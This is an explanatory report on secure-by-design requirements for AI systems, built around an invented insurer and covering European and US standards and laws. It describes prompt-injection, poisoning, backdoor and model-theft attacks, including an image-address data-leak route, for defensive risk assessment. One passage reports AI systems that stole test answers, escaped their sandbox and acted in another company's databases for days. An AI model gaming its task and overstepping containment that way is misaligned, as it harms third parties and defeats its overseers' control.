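# Secure-by-design requirements for AI systems

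## What secure by design means when part of the system is a model

Secure by design means that a technology's maker deals with security from the first design decision until the product's retirement, and carries most of the burden itself. This contrasts with the software industry's long habit of shipping a product, waiting for someone to find the holes, and leaving customers to install the repairs at their own expense. The approach suits any software, but it is harder to apply when part of the software is an AI model, because the model's behaviour comes from training on data rather than from instructions a programmer wrote. Securing an AI system (a model together with the software, data, tools and permissions around it) requires everything that ordinary software security does, plus some measures that ordinary software never needed.

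### Where the idea came from

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) began its secure-by-design campaign in April 2023, describing it as an effort to shift responsibility for security from end users to manufacturers. It published the founding document, *Shifting the Balance of Cybersecurity Risk* (2023), with two other US agencies and partners in six other countries. The document defines a product as secure by design when its maker treats customers' security as "a core business goal, not just a technical feature", and starts from that goal before development begins. A product is secure by default when it resists common attacks out of the box, at no extra charge and with little or no configuration. The agencies compare this to seatbelts, which come with every new car.

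Under the agencies' three principles, makers take ownership of their customers' security outcomes, are radically open about flaws, and put senior executives in charge of security. The agencies admit that this can raise development costs and that secure-by-design products will still have vulnerabilities. They argue that the cost is justified because a large set of vulnerabilities comes from a small set of root causes. A maker who removes one of those causes at the design stage spares every customer the repairs for all the vulnerabilities it would have produced.

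That October, NSA (2023), the US signals intelligence agency, and its partners announced an update that spelled out the principles in more detail. A voluntary pledge with seven security goals followed in May 2024. It had 68 companies at launch, and CISA later counted more than 250. Bob Lord and Lauren Zabierek, the two senior advisers who ran the campaign, left the government in April 2025, and Cybersecurity Dive reported that the campaign's future was in doubt. CISA still had a programme manager for it that June, Kirk Lawrence. In Washington Technology's *Secure by Design is just the start, CISA official says* (2025), he likened the principles to "locking the front door", a first step that does not rule out a burglary.

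By then the idea had spread to AI. In November 2023 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and CISA, with agencies from 16 other countries, issued *Guidelines for secure AI system development*. The guidelines keep the three principles and apply them to design, development, deployment and operation. Their reason for putting the burden on the maker is stronger for AI than for most software. People who use an AI component, including firms that build it into their own products, typically lack the visibility or expertise to judge its risks. So the agencies ask makers to take responsibility for users further down the supply chain. Where a maker cannot remove a risk, it should tell those users which risks they are accepting and how to use the component securely.

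### What carries over from ordinary software

An invented insurer uses three AI systems. The first is a fraud-scoring model that its own data scientists trained on past claims. It scores each new claim, and investigators look into the claims that score high. The second is a customer-reply assistant that runs on a supplier-hosted large language model, which generates text piece by piece. The insurer wrote the assistant's instructions, connected it to policy records, and lets it answer customers and make small changes, such as updating an address. The third is a tool that summarises incoming email for staff. The insurer's office-software supplier switched it on without anyone at the insurer choosing it.

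Most of what the insurer's security team already does applies to all three. In *Software Must Be Secure by Design, and Artificial Intelligence Is No Exception*, CISA officials Lai and Spring argue that AI is a type of software and that its makers should start with the practices other software makers already follow. Programs that open model files should not let those files run untrusted code. Flaws in AI products need public identifiers, like flaws in other software. Models and their data belong in the bill of materials, the machine-readable list of a system's components. Lai and Spring write that AI teams have too often skipped such work and piled up technical debt, meaning shortcuts that take more work to fix later.

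They also hold that AI-specific weaknesses matter mainly once the rest of the system is secure. This is convincing for the fraud model, because a criminal has little reason to work out how to fool the model when an unpatched server lets him change the score directly. It is less convincing for the other two systems. A fully patched email program with a language model inside still takes in text from strangers, and an attack on it may require only one email.

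### What does not carry over

In a conventional claims system, a rule such as "flag any large claim in the first month of a policy" is a line of code that a reviewer can read and a programmer can correct. The fraud model's behaviour comes instead from its weights, the numbers it learned in training, and no single weight contains a rule. If the model misses a certain kind of false claim, the insurer's team must retrain it on different data or put a separate check around it. They must then test again, because retraining can also change the scores of claims that the model used to handle well. For this reason, NCSC and its partners ask makers to treat major changes to data, models or prompts like new versions of the product.

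Testing also provides weaker evidence. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, points out in *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) that with generative models "identical inputs may produce different outputs". An assistant that ignored a malicious instruction during testing may therefore follow the same one later. Cryptographers can prove some schemes secure under stated conditions, but Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) note in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a catalogue of attacks from the US standards agency NIST, that no comparable proofs exist for the machine-learning algorithms in wide use. Developers adopt defences because they appear to work, but new attacks may defeat them.

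The difference from conventional software that matters most for language models is that they don't separate instructions from data. Conventional software can, as the fix for an older flaw called SQL injection shows. SQL is the language programs use to query databases. If a program pastes a visitor's text directly into a query, the visitor can type a fragment of SQL and the database will run it. The fix is a parameterised query, in which the program sends the command and the visitor's text separately, and the database engine never interprets the text as a command. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* explains why language models have no similar fix. A model receives the developer's instructions and a stranger's email as one run of text and predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word), with no internal distinction between instructions and data.

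Developers can mark which part of the text is data, train a model to prioritize the developer's instructions, or scan for known tricks. All of these add a distinction between instructions and data that is not built into language models. David C, a technical director at the NCSC, concluded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never have a complete fix of the kind SQL injection has. He prefers to treat the language model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a component that someone with fewer privileges can manipulate into misusing its own. Designers can reduce the damage by limiting what the model is able to do, but they cannot remove the root cause. This is a problem for secure by design, whose economic argument depends on removing root causes. David C adds that a language model may be the wrong tool if the system's owner cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

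### The main attacks

Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks by what the attacker wants and what the attacker controls. In November 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft successor to their catalogue, open for comment until 18 December. The draft concentrates on agents, which are AI systems that take actions through tools. It uses the term "SI", for super intelligence, which US federal agencies have used in place of "AI" since an executive order of 29 September 2026.

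Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. The attacker may type it directly into the system. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants it in a document, web page or email that the model will process later, and the victim is often the system's rightful user. David C describes a recruiter who asks a model to score CVs, one of which contains hidden text telling the model to approve the candidate. Vassilev and colleagues describe messages that make the model in an email program forward private mail to the attacker, or send copies of the malicious message to everyone in the contact list, so that it spreads like a worm. The damage depends on what the model can access. If the insurer's summariser can only write summaries, an attacker can use it to mislead the person who reads them. The reply assistant can edit policy records, so an attacker who controls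 it can edit them too.

The fraud model takes no instructions, but an attacker can still choose its input. In an evasion attack, the attacker alters that input until the model misclassifies it. Researchers have altered stop signs so that image models classified them as speed limit signs. A fraudster might reword a claim, or split it in two, until the fraud score drops.

In data poisoning, an attacker plants malicious examples in the training data to change what the model learns. This can reduce the model's overall accuracy, cause errors on a few chosen cases, or create a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. Developers who gather data from the public web are exposed because some large datasets are only lists of web addresses, so an attacker can buy a lapsed domain on the list and put new content there. To use a backdoor, an attacker normally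 needs to influence both the training data and the later input. A patient fraud ring could do both to an insurer by first filing small, honest claims that share an odd phrase. Investigators correctly label these claims honest, and the next training round teaches the model to associate the phrase with honesty. The ring then puts the phrase into a large false claim. A firm can also acquire a backdoor by starting from a model that somebody else has poisoned, and researchers have found that such backdoors can survive further training by the new owner.

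The simplest way to steal a model is to copy the file containing its weights. An attacker without access to the file can send the model many queries and train an imitation on the answers. Vassilev and colleagues report that the imitation is not an exact copy but can perform about as well. Query limits slow this process but do not stop a well-funded attacker. The insurer's fraud model is of little use to other firms, but attackers often steal a model to prepare for another attack. With a copy, a fraud ring can test claims in private until one gets a low score, and these tests will not appear in the insurer's logs.

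Models can also leak their training data. Language models memorise some of their training text, and a person who supplies the start of a passage can sometimes get the rest, including email addresses and phone numbers. Attackers can extract more when they already know more of the data. A milder attack, membership inference, establishes only whether a given record was in the training data, for instance by checking whether the model fits that record unusually well. For an insurer that trains on injury claims, even confirming that a record was included may be a disclosure. Lai and Spring conclude that a risk-neutral policy would restrict access to a model as tightly as access to its training data. Few firms could restrict a customer-facing assistant that tightly if they had trained it on customer files, which is a good reason not to train it on them.

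Finally, an attacker can break into the software around the model instead of attacking the model itself. Lai and Spring observe that an attacker can also change a model's output by compromising the machine it runs on. In the insurer's case, someone with a stolen administrator password could rewrite the assistant's instructions. Opening a model file can also run code hidden inside it, and NCSC and its partners tell developers to treat third-party files as untrusted code. Attackers still exploit old weaknesses too. GAO describes a February 2026 incident in which a low-skilled attacker used commercial AI services to help break into several devices that had weak passwords and no second login step.

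### Built, rented or embedded

The insurer's options for dealing with any of these attacks depend on how it got the model. It built the fraud model, it rents the model behind the assistant, and the summariser arrived as part of a product it had already bought.

| Route | What the organisation can see | What it can change | What it can test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built: fraud-scoring model | Training data, code, weights, all inputs and outputs | Everything | The model from inside and outside, before and after each change |
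| Rented: customer-reply assistant | Its own instructions, data and logs; the supplier's documentation | Instructions, connected data, permissions; sometimes further training | The model's behaviour through queries; its own software in full |
| Embedded: email summariser | The feature's output and whatever the supplier discloses | The settings that the supplier offers, perhaps including an off switch | The feature's behaviour through the product, as far as the supplier allows |

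Downloaded models fall between the first two rows. A firm that downloads a model has the weights and can examine or retrain them, but it did not see the original training and cannot rule out a backdoor by inspecting the weights.

Embedded AI can be a software feature or a model inside a device, and the two carry different risks. The supplier of a software feature such as the summariser usually runs the model on its own servers, so the insurer's emails leave the building, and the supplier can replace the model overnight without the insurer asking for a change. With a device, such as a camera that recognises people at the insurer's entrance, the weights may be stored in the camera itself. The data can then stay on site, but the model may go years without an update. An attacker can also buy the same camera and study it at leisure. Researchers have recovered simple neural networks by measuring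 the electromagnetic signals that a chip gives off.

### Who is responsible for what

The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) assigns duties by role, which suits these arrangements better than a simple split between "maker" and "customer". The code is voluntary and led to the European standard ETSI EN 304 223. A developer creates or adapts a model or AI system. An operator ("System Operator" in the code) deploys one within its own infrastructure. A data custodian controls the permissions and integrity of the data the system needs, or sets the policy for that data. End-users, such as the insurer's staff and customers, mostly receive protection and information under the code.

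One firm can hold several roles at once. The insurer is the fraud model's sole developer, operator and data custodian. (The code is inconsistent here. Its definitions make a firm that creates and deploys a model both developer and operator, but its list of common cases classifies a firm that creates a system for in-house use as a developer only.) The assistant has two developers: the supplier that made the model and the insurer that adapted it by adding instructions and access to records. The insurer also operates the assistant. Custody of the data is split, because the insurer controls the policy records but not the text the supplier used for training.

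For the summariser, the supplier is the developer. The insurer is an operator, because the code includes organisations that only use third-party AI components in that role, and it remains the custodian of its own mail. The supplier may also be an operator, since the code's definition covers businesses that deploy AI for others under contract. Under the code, developers must tell operators about any threats that the developers cannot resolve, which for a summariser would include prompt injection, and operators must pass the warning on to end-users. Operators must also test a system before they deploy it, which the insurer could not do because the feature was already running when its staff first noticed it.

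## Which standards and laws set the requirements

The UK code is voluntary, so the insurer breaks no law by running a summariser that it never tested. Some other documents have more legal force, but as of December 2026 most of it has yet to take effect. Europe has a finished but voluntary standard for AI security, and an AI law whose security duties start in December 2027. The main US documents are drafts. The European rules matter most to the insurer because it sells policies in several EU countries.

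### The European standard

EN 304 223, ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), was developed directly from the code. ETSI, a European standards body for telecommunications and computing, issued a first version as a technical specification in April 2025. It then put the text through the approval procedure for a full European Standard and adopted it on 8 December. The standard's definition of end-users still mentions "the voluntary Code".

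National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish EN 304 223 as a national standard and withdraw any standard that conflicts with it. Firms can ignore the standard unless a law or a contract refers to it. The insurer could, for example, write it into its next contract with the assistant's supplier.

The standard covers AI models and systems intended for deployment, including generative AI, but excludes systems that academics build only for research. It has no threshold for size or risk, so it covers both the summariser and the fraud model.

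Its 13 principles cover five phases of a system's life. The four for secure design are to teach staff about AI threats, design for security as well as performance, assess threats and manage the risks, and keep people responsible for the system. The five for secure development cover tracking assets, securing infrastructure, securing the supply chain, documenting data, models and prompts, and testing. Deployment has one principle, on what operators tell end-users. Maintenance has two, on updates and monitoring, and end of life has one, on disposing of data and models.

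ETSI adopts the UK code's roles and states which of them each principle mainly applies to. Eleven of the 13 principles apply to both developers and operators. The documentation principle applies only to developers, and the deployment principle, for which ETSI names no role, falls mostly on operators. This split is more even than the idea of secure by design would suggest, so a firm that only buys AI still has many duties under the standard.

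(People whom a system judges without their using it, such as the insurer's claimants, have no clear place in this scheme. The group that ETSI calls "affected entities" looks like the right one, but its definition covers only those "not directly affected" by AI systems or by decisions that rely on them. This is probably a drafting slip.)

### "Shall" and "should"

In ETSI standards, "shall" marks a requirement, which a firm has to meet to claim conformity, and "should" marks a recommendation, which it may decline. Several tasks in EN 304 223 contain both. ETSI bans the word "must" from its standards except in direct citations.

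| Task | "Shall" | "Should" |
|---|---|---|
| External components and providers | Assess the AI-specific risks of a component; carry out due diligence on a provider | Make sure that the provider follows the standard |
| Testing | Test before release and again before deployment | Use independent testers with relevant skills |
| Updates | Provide security updates where possible | Treat a major update as a new version and test it again |
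| Monitoring | Log what the system and its users do | Analyse the logs |
| Recovery | Adapt disaster recovery plans to attacks on AI | Make sure that staff can restore a known good state |

ETSI mostly requires that an activity take place and often leaves its quality to recommendations. An operator can claim conformity even if it logs every action of an AI system but never reads the logs, and a developer can do so even if only its own programmers tested the system. ETSI gives no reason for these choices. Independent testing may be optional because the baseline is meant for firms of every size, and independent testers who understand AI cost money and may be hard to find.

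The recommendation on updates matters most for rented models. Suppose the insurer tests its assistant before launch, as the standard requires, and six months later the supplier replaces the underlying model. The assistant may now respond differently to a malicious instruction that it used to ignore, but no "shall" provision clearly requires anyone to repeat the security tests. Developers and operators "shall" re-run evaluations on released models that they intend to use, and an assessor might count the replacement as such a model. However, that wording fits a firm choosing a model better than one whose supplier has switched models. The insurer can avoid the dispute by making retesting compulsory in its own security policy.

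### The EU AI Act and its missing standard

The AI Act is an EU regulation, so it binds firms directly. Its main security duties are in Article 15, which requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Article 15(5) deals with attackers and lists data poisoning, the poisoning of pre-trained components, inputs designed to make a model err, attacks on confidentiality, and model flaws. The duty falls on the provider, meaning whoever develops a system and either sells it or puts it into service under its own name. A firm that builds a high-risk system only for its own use is therefore also a provider.

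A system can be high-risk because of its use or because of the product it belongs to. Annex III lists the uses. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement as examples. Annex I lists EU product laws, such as those on medical devices. AI that serves as a safety component in certain products covered by those laws is also high-risk.

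The insurer's fraud model is probably not high-risk. Annex III's insurance entry covers risk assessment and pricing for individuals in life and health insurance, and scoring a claim for fraud is neither. Classification depends on how the model is used, so the answer would change if the insurer started using fraud scores to price health cover. Answering customers' questions and summarising staff email are not on the list either.

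These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) entered into force six days earlier and postponed them. Article 15 now applies from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI under the product laws in Annex I. AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, lists the same two dates. It also lists 2 December 2026 for new prohibitions and transparency duties for AI-generated content, which are separate from Article 15.

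A high-risk system that is lawfully on the market or in service before the high-risk duties start to apply to it is exempt from them until its design changes significantly, and the maker may keep selling new units of the unchanged type. For systems intended for public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed. The exemption could harm security, because a maker who wants to keep it has a reason to put off a redesign, even one that would make the system safer.

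A firm that builds a high-risk system on another company's model may also be unable to get the technical information it needs to demonstrate compliance, even though it bears final responsibility for it. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) point this out in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, a study conducted with a bank's development and compliance teams. The amended Act requires the provider and its supplier to specify in a written contract what information, technical access and help the supplier will give, and breaches of this duty can now lead to fines. The insurer would need such a contract if it ever built a pricing tool for health cover on a rented model.

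EU legislators postponed the high-risk duties largely because the supporting standards were late. The standard for Article 15(5) is the draft prEN 18282, *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems*, which the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC sent to their national members for comment in May 2026. A standards catalogue lists its publication date as 12 January 2027, which would leave providers less than eleven months to apply it before the first deadline.

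A finished standard would have a legal effect that EN 304 223 lacks. Once the EU cites a standard in its Official Journal, authorities presume that a firm following it meets the legal requirements it covers. The EU has not yet cited prEN 18282. EN 304 223 mentions the AI Act only as background and has no annex mapping its provisions to the Act, so the insurer should not treat conformity with it as proof of compliance with Article 15.

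prEN 18282 contains measures to prevent, detect, respond to and resolve each attack that Article 15 lists, and to limit its effects. These measures take up about eleven pages of the draft. Threats to generative models, including prompt injection, which Article 15 does not name, get only about one page. The draft excludes conventional cybersecurity on the grounds that other standards cover it. If a measure is not reasonably attainable, a provider may replace it with another, provided it can justify the choice in its technical documentation.

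### The Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) is the closest legal equivalent to CISA's original idea. It applies to "products with digital elements", in practice most hardware and software sold in the EU, with or without an AI model. Manufacturers must address security in planning, design, development and maintenance, and handle vulnerabilities found during the product's life. According to Cyber Exchange's *From Across the Channel*, the act entered into force on 10 December 2024, its reporting duties have applied since 11 September 2026, and its main duties apply from 11 December 2027. The Digital Omnibus on AI did not change these dates.

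The insurer buys such products but does not sell its fraud model, so the model is outside the act. If the summariser is part of office software that staff install on their computers, the supplier's duties probably extend to it. Its model runs on the supplier's servers, but the act also covers remote processing that a product needs for one of its functions. If staff use the whole office suite through a browser, the suite may count as a pure online service and fall outside the act. The assistant is probably outside the act while it runs on the insurer's website, but if the insurer put it into a mobile app for customers, the insurer would probably become a manufacturer under the act.

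Some products will fall under both EU laws. The camera at the insurer's entrance is a product with digital elements, and it may also be a high-risk AI system if it identifies people by their faces, because Annex III includes biometric identification. Its maker can then use the same cybersecurity work to comply with both laws. Under a paragraph the EU added to the AI Act in 2026, a high-risk system counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements if both the product and its maker's processes meet the Cyber Resilience Act's essential requirements, and if the maker's declaration of conformity covers the Article 15 requirements.

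Because of the condition on the declaration, a maker cannot simply present an ordinary security check as protection against poisoned training data. The rule covers only the cybersecurity part of Article 15, so the maker must prove accuracy and robustness separately. The Cyber Resilience Act has contained this rule since 2024, and legislators repeated it in the AI Act to make it easier to find. For the camera, the AI Act's main duties start on 2 December 2027 and the Cyber Resilience Act's start on 11 December 2027.

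### The US drafts

NIST is still working on two documents that would help a firm secure its AI systems. One, the Cyber AI Profile, applies NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a voluntary guide to managing security risks, to AI. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), a preliminary draft published in December 2025, covers the security of AI systems, the use of AI in cyber defence, and protection against attackers who use AI. The Profile helps organisations decide which of the Framework's outcomes to put first, and does not replace existing frameworks.

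NIST planned to follow this with a fuller public draft in 2026. At its January workshop, participants questioned, among other things, how stable the Profile could remain over time (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2026, *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop*). Three working sessions followed in April and May. In mid-November, NIST's project page, *Cyber SI Profile*, still listed the status as "Reviewing Comments".

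The other project is meant to be more practical. SP 800-53 is NIST's catalogue of security controls, and an overlay selects and adapts controls from it for a particular situation. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* is to have five overlays, covering generative assistants, predictive models, single agents, groups of agents, and developers. A security team could use an overlay almost as a checklist, which is harder to do with the Profile's broad outcomes. So far NIST has released a concept paper, in August 2025, and an annotated outline of the overlay for predictive models, in January 2026. The insurer could use the outline to think about its fraud model, but NIST has not yet released any text of the overlay for its assistant.

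Some US states have passed binding laws for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models. California has required them to publish safety frameworks since January 2026, and laws in New York and Illinois take effect at the start of 2027 (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, November 2026). The assistant's supplier may therefore have duties under these laws, but the insurer does not.

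### Does AI need its own requirements?

There is a disagreement behind these documents about whether AI security is a separate subject. In May 2026, six cybersecurity agencies from Australia, the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK argued that it is not. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which they wrote together, recommends that organisations handle AI within their existing security frameworks. Like Lai and Spring, the agencies treat AI systems as IT systems, which face many of the same threats as any other. They argue that the distinction between AI risks and other security risks increasingly disappears as firms build AI into more of their work.

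The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, makes a similar argument to lawmakers, and its main evidence is an incident at OpenAI. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI researchers gave two AI systems difficult cybersecurity problems. The systems concluded that the best way to score well was to steal the answers. They broke out of the sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain them, and got into the databases of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. There they took thousands of actions over several days.

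Hoffman-Andrews, Noble and Daly (2026), in *EFF to Lawmakers*, argue that stronger sandboxing and monitoring, both long-standing practices, could have prevented the breach or reduced its effects. New laws should therefore close gaps in existing law. McKinney and Python (2026), in *EFF’s AI Cybersecurity Policy Framework*, make the same point about later breaches, most of which the developers detected only long afterwards because they had monitored their tests poorly.

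OpenAI, by contrast, wants governments to set security requirements for everyone who develops, hosts, deploys or uses frontier models. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* says the company's models got past the intended boundaries "despite existing controls". This is compatible with the EFF's account, since a control can exist and still be too weak, but the EFF's account explains more of what happened. Sandboxes are meant to hold programs that try to get out, and monitoring is meant to catch an intrusion that lasts several days. Better practice would not have solved the problem of disclosure, though. According to Fortune, no policy on frontier models at the time would have required anyone to tell the public or a government about the breach.

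ETSI argues that AI needs its own standard because it differs from traditional software. Its examples include data poisoning and indirect prompt injection.

An email attack on the summariser shows a weakness in the agencies' position. Suppose a garage sends the insurer an invoice with hidden text telling the summariser to report that a manager has approved the payment. The office software is fully patched, the sender is genuine and the message contains no malware. The summariser can only read mail and write summaries, so applying least privilege (giving each program only the access its task needs) would change nothing. A clerk reads the summary and pays. A second signature on payments might have stopped the loss, but a conventional security review would not have led anyone to test the summariser with planted instructions.

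The agencies know about this problem. Their guidance describes phishing emails that instruct an email-monitoring agent to download malware. They also recommend AI-specific practices alongside established controls, and admit that the relevant standards are immature. So their position is mainly about who should manage AI risks and within which process, and it leaves room for new controls.

ETSI's reasoning helps less against a stolen access token. The assistant identifies itself to the policy database with a token, a string of characters that works like a password. If the insurer never replaces the token, a thief who copies it can edit policy records without using the model. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a related failure in which an agent that sorts support tickets relies on permissions it received at start-up. An attacker who compromises one of the agent's add-ons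 can then reach account functions that should have required a new check at every request.

Neither failure is related to what a model learned in training. EN 304 223 has general provisions on access control and on limiting permissions, but none on replacing tokens or on how often to recheck a permission. The gap is wider in prEN 18282 because conventional security is outside its scope, so a maker could follow every clause of that draft and still let a thief into the records.

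Much of EN 304 223 is ordinary security practice applied to AI, such as asset inventories, incident plans and a policy for reporting vulnerabilities. An insurer that set up a separate AI programme would do most of this work twice, and might not involve the people who know about tokens. It makes more sense to include the three systems in the existing security programme, as the agencies recommend, and extend it to cover attacks it does not yet address.

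### What applies to the insurer

General digital security law already applies to all three systems. For example, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required most insurers since January 2025 to manage the risks of their information technology, including services they buy from outside. The documents specific to AI or to products apply to some of the systems more than others.

| System | ETSI EN 304 223 (voluntary) | AI Act, Article 15, with draft prEN 18282 | Cyber Resilience Act | NIST overlays (voluntary, unfinished) |
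|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud-scoring model | The insurer is developer, operator and data custodian | Probably not high-risk; this would change if the insurer used it to price life or health cover | Does not apply, because the insurer does not sell the model | Predictive models: annotated outline |
| Customer-reply assistant | The insurer is developer and operator; the supplier is also a developer | Probably not high-risk | Probably does not apply on a website; may apply to the insurer if it offers the assistant in an app | Generative assistants and single agents: planned |
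| Email summariser | The insurer is operator; the supplier is developer | Probably not high-risk | Probably applies to the supplier if the feature is part of installed software; main duties from 11 December 2027 | Generative assistants: planned |

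## Assessing risk from first design to retirement

ETSI requires a first risk assessment while a firm is still deciding whether to create an AI system. The firm has to document the problem it wants to solve, the AI security risks, and how it would reduce them. The insurer could do this for the fraud model and the assistant, but not for the summariser, because nobody there decided to have one. The summariser's assessment has to begin with finding out what the feature is and what it can access. After that, the procedure is the same for all three systems, and it ends only when the insurer retires them and removes their data and connections.

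### Listing the parts

An inventory should cover every model, dataset, prompt, tool and connection. ETSI requires it to show how these depend on each other, since the harm a model can do depends mostly on what it is connected to. The insurer's inventory might begin like this:

| | Fraud-scoring model | Customer-reply assistant | Email summariser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Own weights, with a version number | Supplier's language model | Supplier's language model, version unknown |
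| Data | Past claims and investigators' labels | Policy records | Staff mailboxes |
| Prompts | None | Instructions written by the insurer | Supplier's instructions, not visible |
| Tools | None | Editing policy records | None known |
| Connections | Claims database, investigators' work queue | Policy database, website, supplier's servers | Mail server, staff email program, supplier's servers |

The unknowns belong in the table, because they become questions for the supplier.

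AI features that nobody asked for are the hardest to list. Megas and colleagues warn that suppliers increasingly embed AI in existing products, and that buyers can't always tell which products contain it. The insurer can read release notes, check administrators' settings for new switches, and ask staff what they use. It can also monitor its network traffic, which Megas and colleagues suggest sorting into four groups: people, ordinary automated jobs, AI tools, and anything from outside. This could expose a browser add-on that sends claims files to an AI service. It would probably miss the summariser if the office-software supplier already hosts the mailboxes, because the mail would then reach the model without crossing the insurer's network.

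### Drawing the data flows

The next step is to draw how data moves between the listed parts. Suppose the summariser works as follows. A stranger's email arrives in a mailbox. The supplier's model reads it together with earlier messages in the same mailbox, for context, and writes a summary. The email program displays the summary and fetches any image whose web address appears in it.

The drawing shows that the feature can leak data even though the inventory lists no tools for it and it can only write summaries. An attacker can instruct the model by email to add an image to its summary whose address contains text from another message. When the email program requests the image, it sends that text to the attacker's server, without the clerk clicking anything.

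It helps to mark every point where text from outsiders enters the system and every point where data can leave it. Paths that connect the two through a language model deserve attention first.

### Writing the threat model

A threat model is a written account of who might attack a system, how, and with what effect. Two entries matter most for the summariser. In the first, a criminal emails hidden instructions that make the summariser put confidential text into an image address, which leaks customers' data. In the second, hidden text in the garage's invoice leads a clerk to pay. Blocking remote images would stop the leak but not the payment.

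ETSI recommends that threat models address AI-specific attacks such as data poisoning, membership inference and model inversion (reconstructing training data from a model's outputs). All three apply to the fraud model, but a team that used them as a checklist for the summariser would miss prompt injection, the summariser's main threat. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend two fuller sources, MITRE ATLAS (a public catalogue of attacks on AI) and the lists published by OWASP (a software-security community). They add that these sources may miss some attacks unique to agents.

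Even a systematic method can miss many threats. In *Beyond the Mandate*, Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) catalogued 48 threats to a Google protocol that lets AI agents pay for purchases, using a method that focuses on agents and how they interact. They then gave the same system to an automated tool based on STRIDE, an older method that examines components and data flows. The tool's 124 attack scenarios covered only 32 of the 48 threats, some only in part. Two outside reviewers examined the other 16, and all were ultimately judged valid and distinct. The researchers ran the tool only once for each way of deploying the protocol, so further runs might have found more. Still, the insurer would be wise to use a second method for its assistant, because the assistant can act on records.

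Risk assessment also needs more than one kind of expert. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026) describes security, software and machine-learning teams that work separately and lack a common language for threats. The insurer's data scientists know how retraining could teach the fraud model a fraud ring's phrase, while its security staff know who can write to the claims database. An attacker may need both database access and a retraining round to poison the model, so neither group can describe the whole attack alone.

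### Abilities nobody uses

ETSI requires developers to manage the risk of unneeded functions, such as a model's ability to handle images in a system that needs only text. An unused ability gives an attacker another way to get in or do damage. Testers are also likely to overlook it, because they tend to test the system's intended uses.

If the model behind the summariser can read images, an attacker can put instructions into a photograph of a damaged car, where a filter that scans only text won't find them. The leak through image addresses also depends on an ability the summariser doesn't need, which is including remote images in its summaries. If the supplier's settings can't switch these abilities off, the insurer may still be able to stop its own email program from loading remote images.

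### Estimating likelihood and loss

All the insurer's figures in this example are invented. Suppose attackers send 60 emails a year designed to make the summariser leak confidential mail, and each has a 2% chance of success. Each successful email costs the insurer €200,000 in investigation, customer notices and compensation.

With k attempts a year, a success probability p for each, and a loss L per success, the expected number of successes is k × p, here 60 × 0.02 = 1.2. The expected annual loss is k × p × L, here 1.2 × €200,000 = €240,000. The chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k. The probability that all 60 emails fail is 0.98^60, or about 0.30, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 70%.

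The €240,000 is an average over many years. In about 30% of years the insurer would lose nothing, and in about a third it would suffer two or more leaks and lose at least €400,000.

A filter that halves p to 1% cuts the expected loss to €120,000, but the chance of at least one success, and therefore a leak, falls only to 45%. A second control removes every route by which data can leave, including remote images. The model still obeys 1.2 malicious emails a year on average, and the chance of at least one success is still 70%. But each success now costs only €5,000, mostly in staff time, so the expected loss falls to €6,000.

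Adding the filter after closing the routes would save another €3,000 a year. If it costs more than that, reducing leaks does not justify buying it on its own. The filter might also stop some of the false invoices, but that benefit needs a separate estimate because this calculation covers only leaks.

### How much depends on p

The 2% is the least reliable number in the calculation. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made over 271,000 attempts against 13 models, with success rates from 0.5% to 8.5% across models. Participants could see the whole conversation, which a stranger emailing the insurer cannot, so the insurer's rate might be lower. It could also be far higher for a well-chosen attack. In *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026), which tested models with downloadable weights, an instruction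 presented as a requirement of the document's owner worked 50% of the time, compared with 4% for one presented as an urgent system notice.

| p | Expected successes a year | Chance of at least one | Expected loss, routes open | Expected loss, routes closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.3 | 26% | €60,000 | €1,500 |
| 1% (with the filter) | 0.6 | 45% | €120,000 | €3,000 |
| 2% (starting estimate) | 1.2 | 70% | €240,000 | €6,000 |
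| 8.5% | 5.1 | 99.5% | €1,020,000 | €25,500 |
| 50% | 30 | almost 100% | €6,000,000 | €150,000 |

The expected loss could be anywhere from €60,000 to €6 million with the routes open, but no more than €300,000 with them closed, even if all 60 emails succeeded. The best argument for limiting what a successful email can do is that the insurer no longer needs to know p very accurately.

A small test gives only a rough estimate of how often attacks succeed. *DefenseComposer* (2026), a study of combined defences against prompt injection, notes that if no attack succeeds in 40 runs, the true success rate could still be as high as 8.8%, at 95% confidence. If the true rate were 2%, a test of 40 emails would find no successful attacks about 45% of the time.

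### What the formula assumes

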